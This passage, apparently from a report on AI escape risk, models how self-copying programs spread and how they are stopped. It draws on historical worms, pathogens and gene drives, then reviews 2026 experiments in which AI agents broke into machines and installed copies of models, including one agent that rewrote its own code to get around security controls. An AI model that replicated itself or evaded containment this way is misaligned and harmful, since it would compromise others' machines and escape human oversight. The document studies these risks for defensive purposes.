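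If people removed hardly any copies in the early stages, β was about ln 2 divided by the doubling time. To push R below 1, defenders would have had to remove copies at a rate higher than β, so that the average copy lasted less than 53 minutes for Code Red and less than about 12 seconds for Slammer. Many sites were filtering Slammer's traffic within an hour, even though it was a Saturday, but the earliest filters went up long after the worm had infected almost every machine it could. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), a later article by the same group, concluded that "human response was ineffective".

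Code Red left more time to respond, but many people did not use it to patch their machines. In the last week of July, the share of previously infected machines with the patch rose by about 1.5% a day, although the news had covered the worm heavily and experts expected it back on 1 August. It returned that day and infected about 275,000 machines. The patched share rose substantially only after that, from 32% to 64%.

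### How fast would defenders have to be?

In *Internet Quarantine* (2003), Moore, Shannon and colleagues simulated what it would take to contain a worm like Code Red. Their simulation had 360,000 vulnerable machines scattered among the internet's 4.3 billion possible addresses, and each copy tried ten random addresses a second. They counted a defence as completely effective if it kept the worm to 1% of vulnerable machines after 24 hours, with 95% certainty.

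Researchers compared two defences against a worm. Blacklisting refuses all traffic from machines known to be infected. Content filtering drops any traffic that contains the worm's code, whichever machine sent it. In the best case, where every machine takes part and receives the information at the same moment, blacklisting had to start within 20 minutes of each infection to contain the worm, and filtering within two hours of the first one.

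The 20-minute limit is the point where R equals 1. A copy that tries ten addresses a second needs 2³²/(10 × 360,000) seconds, or about 20 minutes, to find a vulnerable machine. If defenders cut off every copy sooner than that, each copy makes fewer than one new copy on average. Filtering allows more time because defenders can use a single description of the worm to block all its copies at once, including those nobody has found. They only have to start filtering before the worm has doubled too many times.

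The simulated worm doubled about every 14 minutes, by the formula above. That is somewhat faster than the real Code Red, so defenders would have had a little longer to stop the real worm.

These time limits shrink roughly in proportion as worms get faster. To keep a worm with ten times Code Red's rate of infection attempts to 10% of machines, defenders had to respond within 3 minutes with blacklisting or 18 minutes with filtering. For a worm a hundred times as fast as Code Red, they had to begin filtering within about two minutes.

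All of this assumes that everyone takes part. When Moore and colleagues used a map of the real internet instead, they found that containment depends heavily on who takes part. With filters at the borders of three quarters of all customer networks and a two-hour reaction time, the Code Red-like worm still reached more than a quarter of vulnerable machines in a day. The 40 largest internet providers alone could hold it below 5%, because most traffic passes through them.

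Filtering by the 100 largest providers could not keep infections by the worm that spread ten times as fast below 18%, however quickly the providers reacted. Their filters covered about 99% of the routes between vulnerable machines, which cut β to about a hundredth. But nobody in the simulation was removing copies, so β was still larger than δ and the worm kept spreading along the unfiltered routes. Such filtering slows a worm to give people time to patch and clean machines, and it fails if they don't.

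The thresholds are more than twenty years old, and defenders today have much better automatic tools. A worm that doubles in days would also spread far more slowly than anything in these simulations. But the difference between the two defences still matters for AI, because content filtering depends on the copies looking alike. Moore and colleagues point out that if a worm rewrote itself so thoroughly that every copy needed its own description, filtering would work no better than blacklisting. In the simulated network, that would cut the time defenders have from two hours to 20 minutes.

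### Why adaptation matters

Patches are the usual way to make machines immune, and they can work very well against a worm that depends on a single flaw. Suppose R is 4 when every machine is open to infection, so that 75% of machines have to be immune to stop the spread. If 90% of all machines have fixed the flaw, R falls to 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 and the worm dies out.

Now suppose the worm can use any of five flaws, and that owners have fixed each of them on 90% of machines, independently of the others. A machine is immune only if its owner has fixed all five, which is true of 0.9⁵, or 59%, of machines. The other 41% are vulnerable, so R is 4 × 0.41 ≈ 1.6 and the worm spreads. The infected share levels off at about 16% of all machines, even though owners have fixed each flaw on as many machines as before.

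| Flaws the worm can use | Immune machines, if 90% have fixed each flaw | Resulting R | Share of machines that must fix each flaw to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.4 | 75% |
| 2 | 81% | 0.8 | 87% |
| 3 | 73% | 1.1 | 91% |
| 5 | 59% | 1.6 | 94% |
| 10 | 35% | 2.6 | 97% |

With a third flaw, the worm spreads instead of dying out. The last column is a little more encouraging, since raising the patched share from 90% to 95% would stop the five-flaw worm. But the last few per cent tend to be the hardest to patch, because they include machines that nobody looks after. Two months after Microsoft released a patch for the flaw that Code Red exploited, many of the machines the worm had infected were still unpatched.

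*Computer Virus Propagation Models* notes that Nimda, a worm from 2001, spread in four ways, and that no existing model seemed to cover such programs. Nimda's author chose those four ways in advance, so defenders could study the worm and block them one at a time. An AI worm could instead look for whatever weakness each machine has. The prototype that Guan, Blanchard and colleagues built for *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* did this on an isolated test network and reached half of it in about five days.

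The five-flaw calculation probably overstates the problem, because owners do not fix flaws independently. An organisation that installs one patch promptly is likely to install the others too. By mid-August 2001, about 66% of the previously infected machines in the United Kingdom had the Code Red patch, compared with 13% in China. If the same 90% of owners fixed all five flaws, 90% of machines would still be immune and the worm would die out. The real outcome lies between these two cases, depending on how likely owners who patch one flaw are to patch the others.

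The example also assumes that every unpatched machine is open to attack, but many flaws affect only software that few people use. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* identifies the main bottleneck for such worms as exploits (ways of using a flaw) that work without any action by the user, give extensive control of the machine and affect widely used software. An AI that could use a hundred flaws in rarely used software might still be able to attack only a small share of machines.

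A program can also adapt by becoming harder to remove. If it learns to hide so that people find copies half as often, δ halves and R doubles. In the running example, R would rise from 4 to 8, and the immune share needed to stop the program would rise from 75% to 88%. The doubling time would only fall from 2.3 days to 2.0, so anyone watching the growth curve might not notice that the program had become much harder to stop.

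### Where real networks break the model

The model assumes even mixing, where any copy is equally likely to reach any machine. This was nearly true of Code Red and Slammer, which tried addresses at random. It is less true of programs that spread through contacts between people or inside a company. *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* found that real viruses spread more slowly than exponentially, and attributed this to people exchanging software mostly with others nearby. A copy surrounded by infected machines has few new ones to infect, even if most machines elsewhere are clean. Companies deliberately create a similar effect by dividing their networks into separate parts.

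Uneven connections can also help a program survive. Many viruses of the 1990s lingered for a long time on a very small share of computers. *Epidemics and immunization in scale-free networks* explains that the even-mixing model can produce this only if the rate of spread is almost exactly at the threshold, which would be an unlikely coincidence across so many viruses. *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks* offers another explanation, that in a network where most machines have few connections and a few hubs have a great many, an infection can keep returning through the hubs. In an idealised network of this kind, the threshold disappears and even a program with a very low rate of spread persists. Protecting machines at random then helps little, but protecting the hubs can help a great deal.

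R is also an average, so copies can differ widely in how many others they infect. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) measured how harmful content passed between AI agents that share messages and memory. Among agents infected early enough to have time to spread it, 43% infected no others, while the 20% that spread it most caused 62% of the later infections. R fell below 1 as uninfected agents ran out, which the model predicts.

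The rates also change over time. Many of the machines infected with Code Red were office computers that people switched off in the evening, so the number of active copies rose and fell with the working day. After about three minutes, Slammer's copies were sending more than 55 million probes a second and competing for the same bandwidth, so the worm grew more slowly than the model predicted. Defenders change the rates too, usually in their own favour, once they understand the program.

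The SIS model, which assumes that a cleaned machine becomes vulnerable again, fits the first days of Code Red well. Restarting an infected computer removed the worm, but on 19 July so many copies were active that some machines were reinfected while their owners were installing the patch. The SIR model fits better over a longer period, because patched machines stay immune to that flaw and the outbreak eventually ends. If a program kept finding new flaws, patched machines might not stay immune, and the SIS model would again fit better.

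Finally, the model assumes that each copy works alone, so a thousand copies are exactly a thousand times as productive as one. Cooperating AI agents might do better. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, modelled agents that pool their work to break into new machines, so a larger group is more likely to succeed and R rises with the number of agents. In their example, 20% of joint attempts must succeed for new agents to replace lost ones. A group of 16 succeeds only 10% of the time, so R is 0.5 and the group shrinks. Each doubling of the group reduces the chance of failure by only about 2.4%, but R still reaches 1 at about 463 agents. A group larger than that grows, even though its individual agents are no more capable.

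Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, after the biologist who studied how animals such as goldfish survive better in groups. Crawley and Tanaka describe their model as a toy and do not claim that any existing system is near such a threshold. The model also leaves out reasons large groups might do worse, such as being easier to detect or running short of machines to take over. Still, it reveals a gap in testing. OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem, but its published results for groups of agents on cybersecurity tasks stop at 16. If cooperation helps even slightly, a test that finds R below 1 for 16 agents does not establish that R would be below 1 for 10,000.

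## What happened when other self-copying things got loose?

Once something that copies itself has spread widely, people rarely manage to recall every copy. Smallpox is the best example of success, and eradicating it took a worldwide campaign. But many escapes that nobody fully reversed did limited harm, because people removed most of the copies or kept the rest from doing anything.

### The Morris worm

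Robert Tappan Morris was a first-year graduate student at Cornell when he released a worm onto the internet on 2 November 1988. According to *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit's ruling on his appeal, he wanted to show how poor network security was. He meant the worm to spread widely without drawing attention, so each copy checked whether a machine was already infected and normally left it alone if it was. Morris worried that administrators would protect their machines by making them falsely report that they were already infected, so he made the worm copy itself anyway one time in seven.

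Morris had badly underestimated how often copies would check the same machine. *The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991) records more than 225 infection attempts on one machine at the University of Chicago in seven and a half hours. If every attempt had reached the check, the one-in-seven rule would have left about 32 extra copies on that machine. Morris had expected ordinary shutdowns, which happened every week or two, to clear away surplus copies. But copies built up much faster than shutdowns could clear them, and machines slowed to a halt or crashed.

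Morris phoned a friend at Harvard, who posted an anonymous warning at 3:34 the next morning with three short instructions for stopping the worm. The worm had clogged the network, and the warning took more than 24 hours to get through.

Other people's fixes ran into the same problem. Programmers at Berkeley had emergency measures ready by 5 a.m., but Spafford, at Purdue University, could not read the email about them at 7:30 because Purdue's machines were overloaded. Some sites had disconnected themselves to keep the worm out, so they could not receive the fixes. Purdue installed the first patch and discovered that afternoon that the worm had come back through a second flaw. People at Berkeley and MIT had known for 12 hours that the patch was not enough but had not publicised it.

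Berkeley posted its final patches two days after the worm's release. By then the worm had reached thousands of the roughly 60,000 computers on the internet. The damage was limited because it could run on only two families of machine. At the University of Pennsylvania, it made 210 attempts without infecting anything. Cleaning up cost between $200 and more than $53,000 per site. Morris received three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

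The worm's author could not recall it, but Spafford credits an improvised group of "Worm hunters" with stopping it quickly. It helped that the worm was conspicuous, that expert administrators looked after most of the machines, and that nobody released an improved version while the group was working.

### Conficker

The people fighting the Conficker worm had none of these advantages. It appeared on 21 November 2008 and was designed to build a botnet, a group of infected computers that someone can control remotely. Four weeks earlier, Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw the worm used, but one security company estimated that 30% of Windows computers still lacked the patch in January 2009.

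The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a history commissioned by the US Department of Homeland Security, describes how defenders tried to stop the worm's author from sending instructions to infected machines. Each day, the machines generated a list of 250 web addresses and tried to contact them for instructions. The author needed to register only one of these addresses, so defenders had to register or block all of them every day. Microsoft, antivirus companies, academics and the organisations that manage internet addresses formed a working group to do this.

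The author responded with a new version that would generate 50,000 addresses a day from 1 April 2009. The group had less than three weeks to arrange for registries in more than 100 countries to block them, and mostly succeeded. But mistakes in March had let the author move nearly a million machines to the new version. In April these machines began showing advertisements for fake antivirus software, which close to a million people bought. In 2011, police in several countries arrested people linked to the $72 million scheme.

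The Conficker Working Group thought its biggest success was keeping the worm's author from controlling the botnet, and its biggest failure was not getting the infected machines cleaned. By some estimates, the worm had infected 15 million computers at its peak (Schwartz 2011, *Conficker Group Offers Roadmap For Stopping Worm*). More than five million still had it in January 2011 (Chapman 2011, *Headless Conficker worm lives in computers*).

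Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, measured how the number of infections then changed. Infected machines kept trying to contact the blocked addresses, so defenders could count them by logging the attempts. The worm's author had given up, so the numbers mostly reflected how fast people cleaned or replaced their machines. The worm kept growing in most countries until about the end of 2010, almost two years after the patches were out. Infections then fell by 37% a year in the median country. Nearly a million machines still had the worm after six years.

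At a decline of 37% a year, the number of infections halves about every 18 months, and five million would take about 33 years to fall to one. Several countries had set up national centres to help people clean their computers, but infections fell no faster there. Asghari and colleagues suggest that internet providers may have decided that a botnet nobody controlled was not worth cleaning up. They think this was a mistake, because a machine infected with Conficker is open to other attacks too. About 15% of the internet addresses they linked to GameoverZeus, a newer and more dangerous botnet, also appeared in the Conficker logs, although a stricter day-by-day comparison gave 6%.

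### WannaCry and the trouble with off switches

WannaCry encrypted people's files and demanded money to unlock them. It started spreading on 12 May 2017 and hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) into its effects on England's National Health Service (NHS). It disrupted at least 80 of the 236 NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other services, and led to an estimated 19,000 cancelled appointments.

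Every infected NHS organisation was vulnerable because it ran an unpatched or unsupported version of Windows. NHS Digital, the service's technology agency, had issued warnings in March and April. It had also inspected 88 trusts before the attack and none had passed, but it had no power to make them fix anything.

In *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (MalwareTech, 2017), security researcher Marcus Hutchins describes what stopped the WannaCry worm. He ran a copy on a test machine and noticed that it tried to contact an unregistered web address. He registered the address to track infections, a standard practice he had followed with several thousand others over the previous year. WannaCry encrypted files only if the address did not respond, so once he had registered it, new copies everywhere shut themselves down.

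Hutchins did not know this until the evening. A colleague first told him that registering the address had set off the encryption, and he had to run the worm with and without access to the address to find out what he had done. He doubts that the author meant the address check as an off switch. He thinks the author wanted the worm to shut down on test systems that answer for every address, even ones that do not exist. He also warned that someone could easily remove the check and try again.

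People altered the WannaCry worm to bypass its off switch. Sophos' *The WannaCry hangover* (2019) reports that the security company blocked 4.3 million attempts to spread WannaCry in August 2019 alone. It had analysed 2,725 altered versions, all of which could bypass the off switch. Luckily, nearly all of them were also broken and could not encrypt anything. These harmless versions probably lasted because they could spread where the original could not and gave computer owners little reason to remove them, although the worm did not evolve by itself.

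The original WannaCry is also still circulating. PC Gamer's *WannaCry ransomware could still wreak havoc if there’s an internet outage* cites a count of almost 640,000 internet addresses that contacted the off switch in one week. One machine can use several addresses, so the count doesn't show how many machines were infected, but it suggests that many dormant copies depended on one web address staying online. In the second quarter of 2026, WannaCry still accounted for 7.14% of users attacked by ransomware, according to Kaspersky figures that Adaptive Security quotes.

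In late 2023, someone deliberately used an off switch for Mozi, a botnet of home routers, video recorders and similar devices. Either its creators or the Chinese authorities sent the infected devices an update that removed the original program. Nearly two years later, Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen still found about 12,500 infected devices a day (*MoZombie*), similar to other researchers' counts from 2019 and 2022. Each infected device can pass on the program itself, so there is no central server to shut down. Mozi still spreads through the same old flaws because many of these devices never get patched.

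### The rabbit virus that left its island

People have also released self-copying organisms on purpose, or planned to. These cases test trial and error more directly, because scientists often hoped to learn from small experiments before attempting anything larger.

European rabbits do enormous damage to Australian farmland and native plants. In 1991 Australian scientists imported a calicivirus that kills rabbits, and laboratory tests suggested that it would not infect native animals. In March 1995 they began testing the virus in pens on Wardang Island, a few kilometres off the coast of South Australia. The results were supposed to help the government decide whether to release it.

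The virus escaped from the pens around the end of September. Staff tried to contain it by killing the rabbits nearby, but by late October it was killing rabbits on the mainland nearly 300 kilometres away. Flies had probably carried it, but the scientists had designed their containment mainly to stop rabbits from spreading it.

Nobody got the escaped virus back. The government approved its use about a year after the escape, when it had already spread across much of southern Australia, and officials then released it at hundreds more sites. In dry regions it killed more than 90% of rabbits at first, and native plants began to recover. Rabbits later evolved some resistance.

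The outcome was roughly what the scientists had hoped for, and the virus did not harm people. But the trial had still failed, because the virus was permanently established in Australia before anyone had decided to release it. In July 1997, New Zealand's government refused permission to introduce the same virus. Within weeks, farmers had smuggled it in and were spreading it themselves.

### Vaccine-derived polio

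The oral polio vaccine contains live, weakened poliovirus. Vaccinated children shed it for a few weeks, and it can spread to other children and protect some of them, which is useful where many children miss their vaccinations. The vaccine is cheap and easy to give. Polio vaccination has prevented an estimated 20 million cases of paralysis since 1988.

But if too few people in an area are immune, the weakened virus can keep spreading for a year or more. It mutates as it goes and can regain the ability to paralyse. Scientists first recognised an outbreak of this kind in 2000, on the Caribbean island of Hispaniola. Fewer than one in a hundred infections causes paralysis, so by the time doctors see a case of paralysis, the virus has usually infected hundreds of people.

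The attempt to correct this went badly. Wild poliovirus comes in three types, and type 2 had disappeared by 1999, so the type 2 part of the vaccine was causing paralysis without preventing much. In April 2016, 155 countries and territories stopped using it within about two weeks. But vaccine-derived type 2 virus was still circulating in some places, and children born after the change had little protection against catching it and passing it on. When outbreaks followed, health workers had to fight them with more live type 2 vaccine, which sometimes started new outbreaks. By 2024 these outbreaks had paralysed more than 3,300 children.

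Since 2021 health workers have mostly used a redesigned type 2 vaccine that is much less likely to regain its strength. It has started a few outbreaks, but far fewer than the old vaccine would have. So trial and error did continue after release, but it was slow, and children were paralysed in the meantime. Even counting those children, the vaccine has done far more good than harm, so it is a poor argument against ever releasing something that spreads. But it does show that tests before release may not reveal how a self-copying thing will behave after a year of copying.

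### Can anyone run a small trial of a gene drive?

A gene drive is a genetic element that gets into more than the usual half of an animal's offspring. Scientists hope to use gene drives against malaria, for example by making mosquitoes infertile or unable to carry the parasite.

Take an ideal drive that a carrier passes to all its offspring and that costs the carrier nothing. If a fraction p of the gene copies in a population have the drive, the fraction without it is 1 − p. In each generation that fraction gets squared, because an offspring lacks the drive only if it inherits a drive-free copy from both parents. After n generations, the share with the drive is

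1 − (1 − p)^(2ⁿ)

While a gene drive is rare, its share roughly doubles every generation. If it starts at 0.1%, it reaches 64% after ten generations, or about a year for mosquitoes. Real drives spread less well because they usually harm their carriers and some animals develop resistance to them.

A small field trial is hard to design because a few escaped animals might be enough to start the spread. Charleston Noble, Kevin Esvelt and colleagues modelled this in 2018 and concluded that existing types of self-spreading drive would probably invade most connected wild populations, even if the release was small and some animals were resistant. Esvelt, an MIT biologist who had helped propose these drives in 2014, came to regret suggesting the self-spreading kind for conservation. Other researchers think a trial could be safe somewhere isolated enough, such as São Tomé and Príncipe, islands more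 than 200 kilometres off the African coast. They are much farther from the mainland than Wardang Island is, but someone could still carry mosquitoes across by boat or plane.

The other approach is to build in a limit. In a "daisy-chain" drive, element C helps element B spread, and B helps A, but nothing helps C. C dwindles over the generations, then B does, and finally A stops spreading. Other designs spread only if carriers make up a large share of the population, so a drive carried by a few stray animals should die out, and people could reverse a release by adding enough ordinary animals.

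These limits would require developers to release many more animals and keep doing so, which may be too expensive for a disease that covers a continent. The limits could also fail. Noble and colleagues noted that genetic material might move between the links of a daisy chain and produce an element that sustains itself. By 2025 nobody had released a self-spreading gene drive in the wild, partly because the field's own researchers were cautious.

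### SARS and smallpox

SARS emerged in southern China in November 2002 and spread to nearly 30 countries. It infected about 8,100 people and killed 774 of them. Early on, each patient infected about three others, so under the model the outbreak should have kept growing. Nobody had a vaccine or an effective drug. Health workers isolated patients and traced and quarantined their contacts, and on 5 July 2003 the World Health Organization announced that the outbreak was over.

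This worked mainly because people with SARS were most infectious about a week or more after they fell ill, so isolating them promptly prevented most transmission. The related virus that causes COVID-19 spreads before symptoms appear, and similar methods failed to contain it in most countries. SARS also escaped from laboratories several times after the outbreak ended. In the worst escape, in Beijing in 2004, nine people caught it and one died before health workers stopped it again. That makes luck a less likely explanation for the success in 2003.

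Smallpox was still infecting at least ten million people a year when the World Health Organization intensified its campaign in 1967. Vaccinating whole populations had not been enough in crowded countries, so health workers also searched for cases and vaccinated everyone around each one. The last natural case was in Somalia in October 1977. A laboratory in Birmingham, England, was probably the source of a fatal infection in 1978. Today the virus officially exists in only two laboratories.

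Several features of smallpox made it easier to eradicate. The virus infected only humans, so it could not survive in animals and spread back to people. Nearly everyone who could pass it on had an obvious rash. The vaccine gave lasting protection and often worked even a few days after exposure. Still, eradication came more than 180 years after the first smallpox vaccine, and the disease killed roughly 300 million people in the twentieth century. The eradication of smallpox shows that people can sometimes recall a self-copying thing, but it is no evidence that they can do it quickly.

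### What decided the outcome

| Case | How visible were the copies? | Where could they survive? | What worked against them? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm | Very | Few places, once patched | Patches | Stopped within days |
| Conficker | Hardly | Neglected computers | Blocking its addresses | Author cut off, but infections lasted for years |
| WannaCry | Very, until altered versions spread | Unpatched computers | Off switch, patches | Original halted in a day, altered versions kept spreading |
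| Rabbit calicivirus | Dead rabbits were visible, flies were not | Wild rabbits | Nothing | Permanent |
| Vaccine-derived polio | Hardly | Under-vaccinated communities | Vaccines, with a risk of new outbreaks | Continuing |
| SARS | Mostly | Wild animals | Isolation and tracing | Human outbreak ended |
| Smallpox | Very | Only humans | Vaccine and case-finding | Eradicated |

Hidden copies and places to survive seem to matter more than speed for whether people can stop a self-copying thing for good. The Morris worm and WannaCry spread in hours, and people halted both within days, while vaccine-derived polio spreads over months and still circulates. Speed did affect how much damage was done before anyone could respond, as with the Slammer worm.

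The Sality botnet is an extreme example of hidden copies. Owners of infected machines typically did not know they were infected, according to the US Department of Justice. Europol figures reported by CircleID indicate that the botnet had operated since 2003 and reached up to a million machines at its peak. CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* (2026) describes how the company, police and others cut the operator off from the botnet on 31 August 2026, when more than 15,000 machines were still infected. They isolated the machines but did not clean them.

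When many machines share a weakness, a worm can use it to spread across the world, but one patch can also protect everyone who installs it. Defenders lose that advantage against a worm that adapts to each machine, like the AI prototype that Guan and colleagues built.

An off switch works only on copies that still have it. WannaCry's off switch was an accident, and the versions that spread later did not have it. A developer who adds one on purpose could do better, but would have to make it hard to remove and make sure it reached every copy.

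Coordinated responses made a large difference in nearly every success, and they rarely had to be perfect. The Conficker group missed its chance to clean the infected machines but still prevented most of the harm those machines could have done. For people who hope to control a released AI, limiting its harm is a more realistic goal than recalling every copy. Conficker would be a much less reassuring example if the remaining copies could do harm without instructions, which Conficker's mostly could not.

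### Which cases make history

These cases are not a random sample. Most computer viruses never spread much, and a worm that dies out after infecting twelve machines does not prompt a government inquiry. Hutchins had registered thousands of addresses before the one that made him famous. If the famous cases are the ones that got out of hand, they make self-copying things look harder to stop than they usually are.

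Spafford mentions that researchers at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto built worms around 1980 to do useful work across a network. In 1982, John Shoch and Jon Hupp described leaving a small worm running overnight and finding about a hundred crashed machines in the morning. The program had become corrupted, and each machine it reached crashed, so it kept trying others. They had prepared for something like this, and stopped the worm with a special message telling every copy to shut down.

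The sample is also biased the other way. An escape that killed everybody would leave no one to record it, so the record would contain no such case even if the risk had been substantial. Infections that nobody has noticed are missing too, and Sality's long life suggests that some may be large. Many accounts also come from people with a stake in them. The Rendon Group based its history on interviews with 15 members of the working group it was assessing, and Sophos and CrowdStrike sell protection against the kinds of threats they describe.

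We can't calculate the net effect of these biases. The cases are good evidence about how particular attempts at recall succeed or fail, which depends on details such as a clogged network or a visible rash, but not about how often an escape becomes permanent. We therefore can't use them to estimate the unrecoverable fraction q that the argument about trial and error depends on.

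## Can today's AI systems copy themselves onto other machines?

AI systems can now break into a poorly protected machine, install a working model on it, and have the copy do the same to another machine. Two research groups demonstrated this in 2026. In both cases the researchers had told the system to spread, and nobody was trying to stop it. There is much less evidence on whether an AI could spread against active defenders, or whether one would try to spread without being told.

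To run its weights on another machine, an AI system first has to gain control of that machine. It also has to copy its harness, the software that lets a model run commands and work through a long task. The spread stops after one step unless the copy can repeat this process by itself.

### The first tests

In December 2024, Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two openly available models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, had made running copies of themselves. They tested 32 systems for a second paper in March 2025, and 11 succeeded. One mid-sized Alibaba model succeeded in 70% of attempts. However, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* that Pan's team gave the systems direct access to where the copy would run. The tests therefore measured whether a model could install itself without testing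 whether it could break into another machine.

In 2025 Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published RepliBench, which splits self-replication into 86 tasks in 20 groups. The tasks cover obtaining resources, getting a model's weights out of a developer's servers, installing the model on new machines and keeping it running there for a long time. The researchers tested five leading models and concluded that none posed a credible threat of self-replication, although the models had many of the component skills and were improving rapidly.

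Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. This is a lenient standard, since a model that succeeds on 7% of attempts meets it. AISI wanted an early warning because it thought autonomous replication might be especially hard to reverse, and a lenient standard suits that purpose. It is less useful for judging whether a model could do everything in sequence, since a system that passes each of four independent stages half the time passes all four only about 6% of the time.

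According to Air and colleagues, scores on the institute's tests of self-replication skills kept rising, from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. But until 2026 nobody had published a test in which a model had to break into a machine, copy itself there and have the copy carry on.

### Palisade's experiment

Air and colleagues ran that test at Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities. They put an AI agent on one simulated machine and a website with a single planted flaw on another. In one prompt, they named the second machine as the target and told the agent to break into it and install a complete copy of a model and its harness there. The agent got no human help after that, and the harness approved every command automatically. For the open-weight models, a second agent took over after the break-in, because both jobs together tended to involve more text than one agent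 could keep track of. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered questions.

The table gives results for the main models. The usual figures leave out runs in which the model refused the task, so the last column includes them as failures.

| Model | Weights it installed | Success, leaving out refusals | Success, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen's | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen's | 16% | 14% |
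| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen's | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen's | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen's | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 33% | 27% |

Claude's success rate rose from 6% to 81% between models released nine months apart. Each figure comes from only 36 runs, but the gap is too large to be explained by chance. Based on 95% confidence intervals, the older model's true rate is probably below 18% and the newer model's is probably above 65%.

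Claude Opus 4, the oldest Claude model tested, took full control of the target in all 36 runs, but it finished copying the weights in only eight and got the model answering in two. Opus 4.6 took control in 35 runs, copied the weights in all of those, and got the model answering in 29. The rise in the success rate from 6% to 81% therefore came almost entirely from getting better at installing software. The experiment could not have detected any improvement in hacking, because the target was so easy to break into that Opus 4 already succeeded every time.

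The Claude and GPT models installed the weights of Qwen, a family of open-weight models from Alibaba, rather than their own, which sit on their developers' servers, where the models cannot normally reach them. If Opus 4.6 installs Qwen3.5-122B on a machine, the next attack depends on the abilities of Qwen, which succeeded in 19% of attempts. To copy itself, a Claude model would first have to get its own weights out of Anthropic, which the experiment did not test.

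The Qwen models copied themselves, and some of the copies made more copies. When Air and colleagues started a copy of Qwen3.5-122B against a new target with a different flaw, it succeeded 9% of the time. At the next step, the success rate was 6%. Many of the attempts failed because file transfers took too long or the model ran out of room for text, problems that better software might fix.

A copy can try again after failing, so low success rates like these may not stop it from spreading. At a 6% success rate, it would need about 17 attempts on average to make one new copy, or about 70 if refusals count as failures. Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, so even 70 attempts would take about three days if failures took no longer. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intruder. If suitable targets were everywhere, R would therefore be well above 1.

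The larger Qwen model needs a server with about 119 gigabytes of free space and two expensive graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models. The smaller one needs one such GPU. Few publicly reachable servers have them. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is likely to be finding machines that are reachable, vulnerable and powerful enough, which their agents did not have to do.

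The researchers also tested whether a model could copy itself from machine to machine over the internet, using rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. They gave Qwen3.6-27B one prompt on the first machine. It broke into the second, copied itself there and passed on the prompt. The copies continued to the fourth machine, where the researchers stopped them after 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers had arranged for each machine to find the next under the same name, so the test confirms that copying works over the real internet but doesn't show that the model could have found the next machine on its own.

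Qwen3.5-122B refused 62% of the first-step runs, often on the grounds that they involved unauthorised access, and GPT-5.4 refused 56%. The refusals depended on how the researchers described the task, and anyone with an open model's weights can train it to stop refusing.

### The Toronto worm

In Palisade's experiment, each agent attacked one named machine. Guan and colleagues, at the University of Toronto and partner institutions, released their agent into a network without telling it what was there. The network imitated a company's, with 33 virtual machines that included servers, office computers and household-type devices. The researchers ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each time.

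The worm used an ordinary open-weight model from 2025 that fits on one GPU. Earlier studies had found that models of this size were bad at hacking because they lost track of passwords they had found, repeated attacks that had already failed and wrote faulty code. Guan and colleagues suspected that the models lacked information more than reasoning ability, so they built a harness to supply it. The harness divides an attack into eight phases, gives the model relevant security guidance, keeps notes for it, and makes it move on when it gets stuck. Copies of the worm also share information and avoid attacking the same machine twice.

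So the result shows what the model and the harness can do together. Skilled people had to build the harness, and an escaped model would not have it by default. But they only had to build it once, because each copy includes it.

In an average run, the worm gained administrator access to 23.1 of the 33 machines, or 70%, and copied itself to 20.4, or 62%. (The paper's figure of 73.8% of the network exploited seems to come from dividing the 23.1 machines by the 31.3 flaws the worm found.) The longest line of descent was seven generations, and the average run reached about five. The worm took about five days to reach half of the network, so the number of copies doubled roughly every 30 hours in that period, with nobody removing them.

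The copies on machines without a suitable GPU could not function alone, so they sent their questions to copies on machines that had one. At the start, all the reasoning came from GPU machines outside the network, which the researchers treated as earlier victims. If one GPU machine failed, the copies switched to another, but a worm of this kind still needs to infect some powerful machines.

The worm also exploited three flaws that became public in 2026, after its model's training data ended. It did this by reading the warnings about them. WannaCry struck about two months after the patch for its flaw came out. A worm that can exploit a flaw within days of the warning would leave people far less time to install a patch.

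Several times, after failing to break into a machine or copy itself, the agent rewrote its own code without being told to, sometimes to get around security controls on the machine it was running on. The researchers had expected that they couldn't rely on any barrier within the agent's reach, so they enforced containment from outside the virtual machines.

Every machine on the network had at least one planted flaw, and none ran software to detect or block attacks. Guan and colleagues write that they tested whether the worm could reason about realistic flaws, not whether it could find rare targets or avoid detection, and they deliberately did not teach it to hide. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) therefore treats the experiment as stronger evidence that an AI worm can adapt than that it can operate in secret. The paper adds that patching, isolating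 infected machines, dividing networks and cancelling stolen passwords would still cut off the worm's routes.

### Television boxes and small models

Both experiments required machines with powerful chips, which are relatively rare and usually have someone looking after them. Zhou and Freeman, of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, investigated whether an AI could manage without such machines. Their three main tests, published in October 2026, each cover a different part of the problem.

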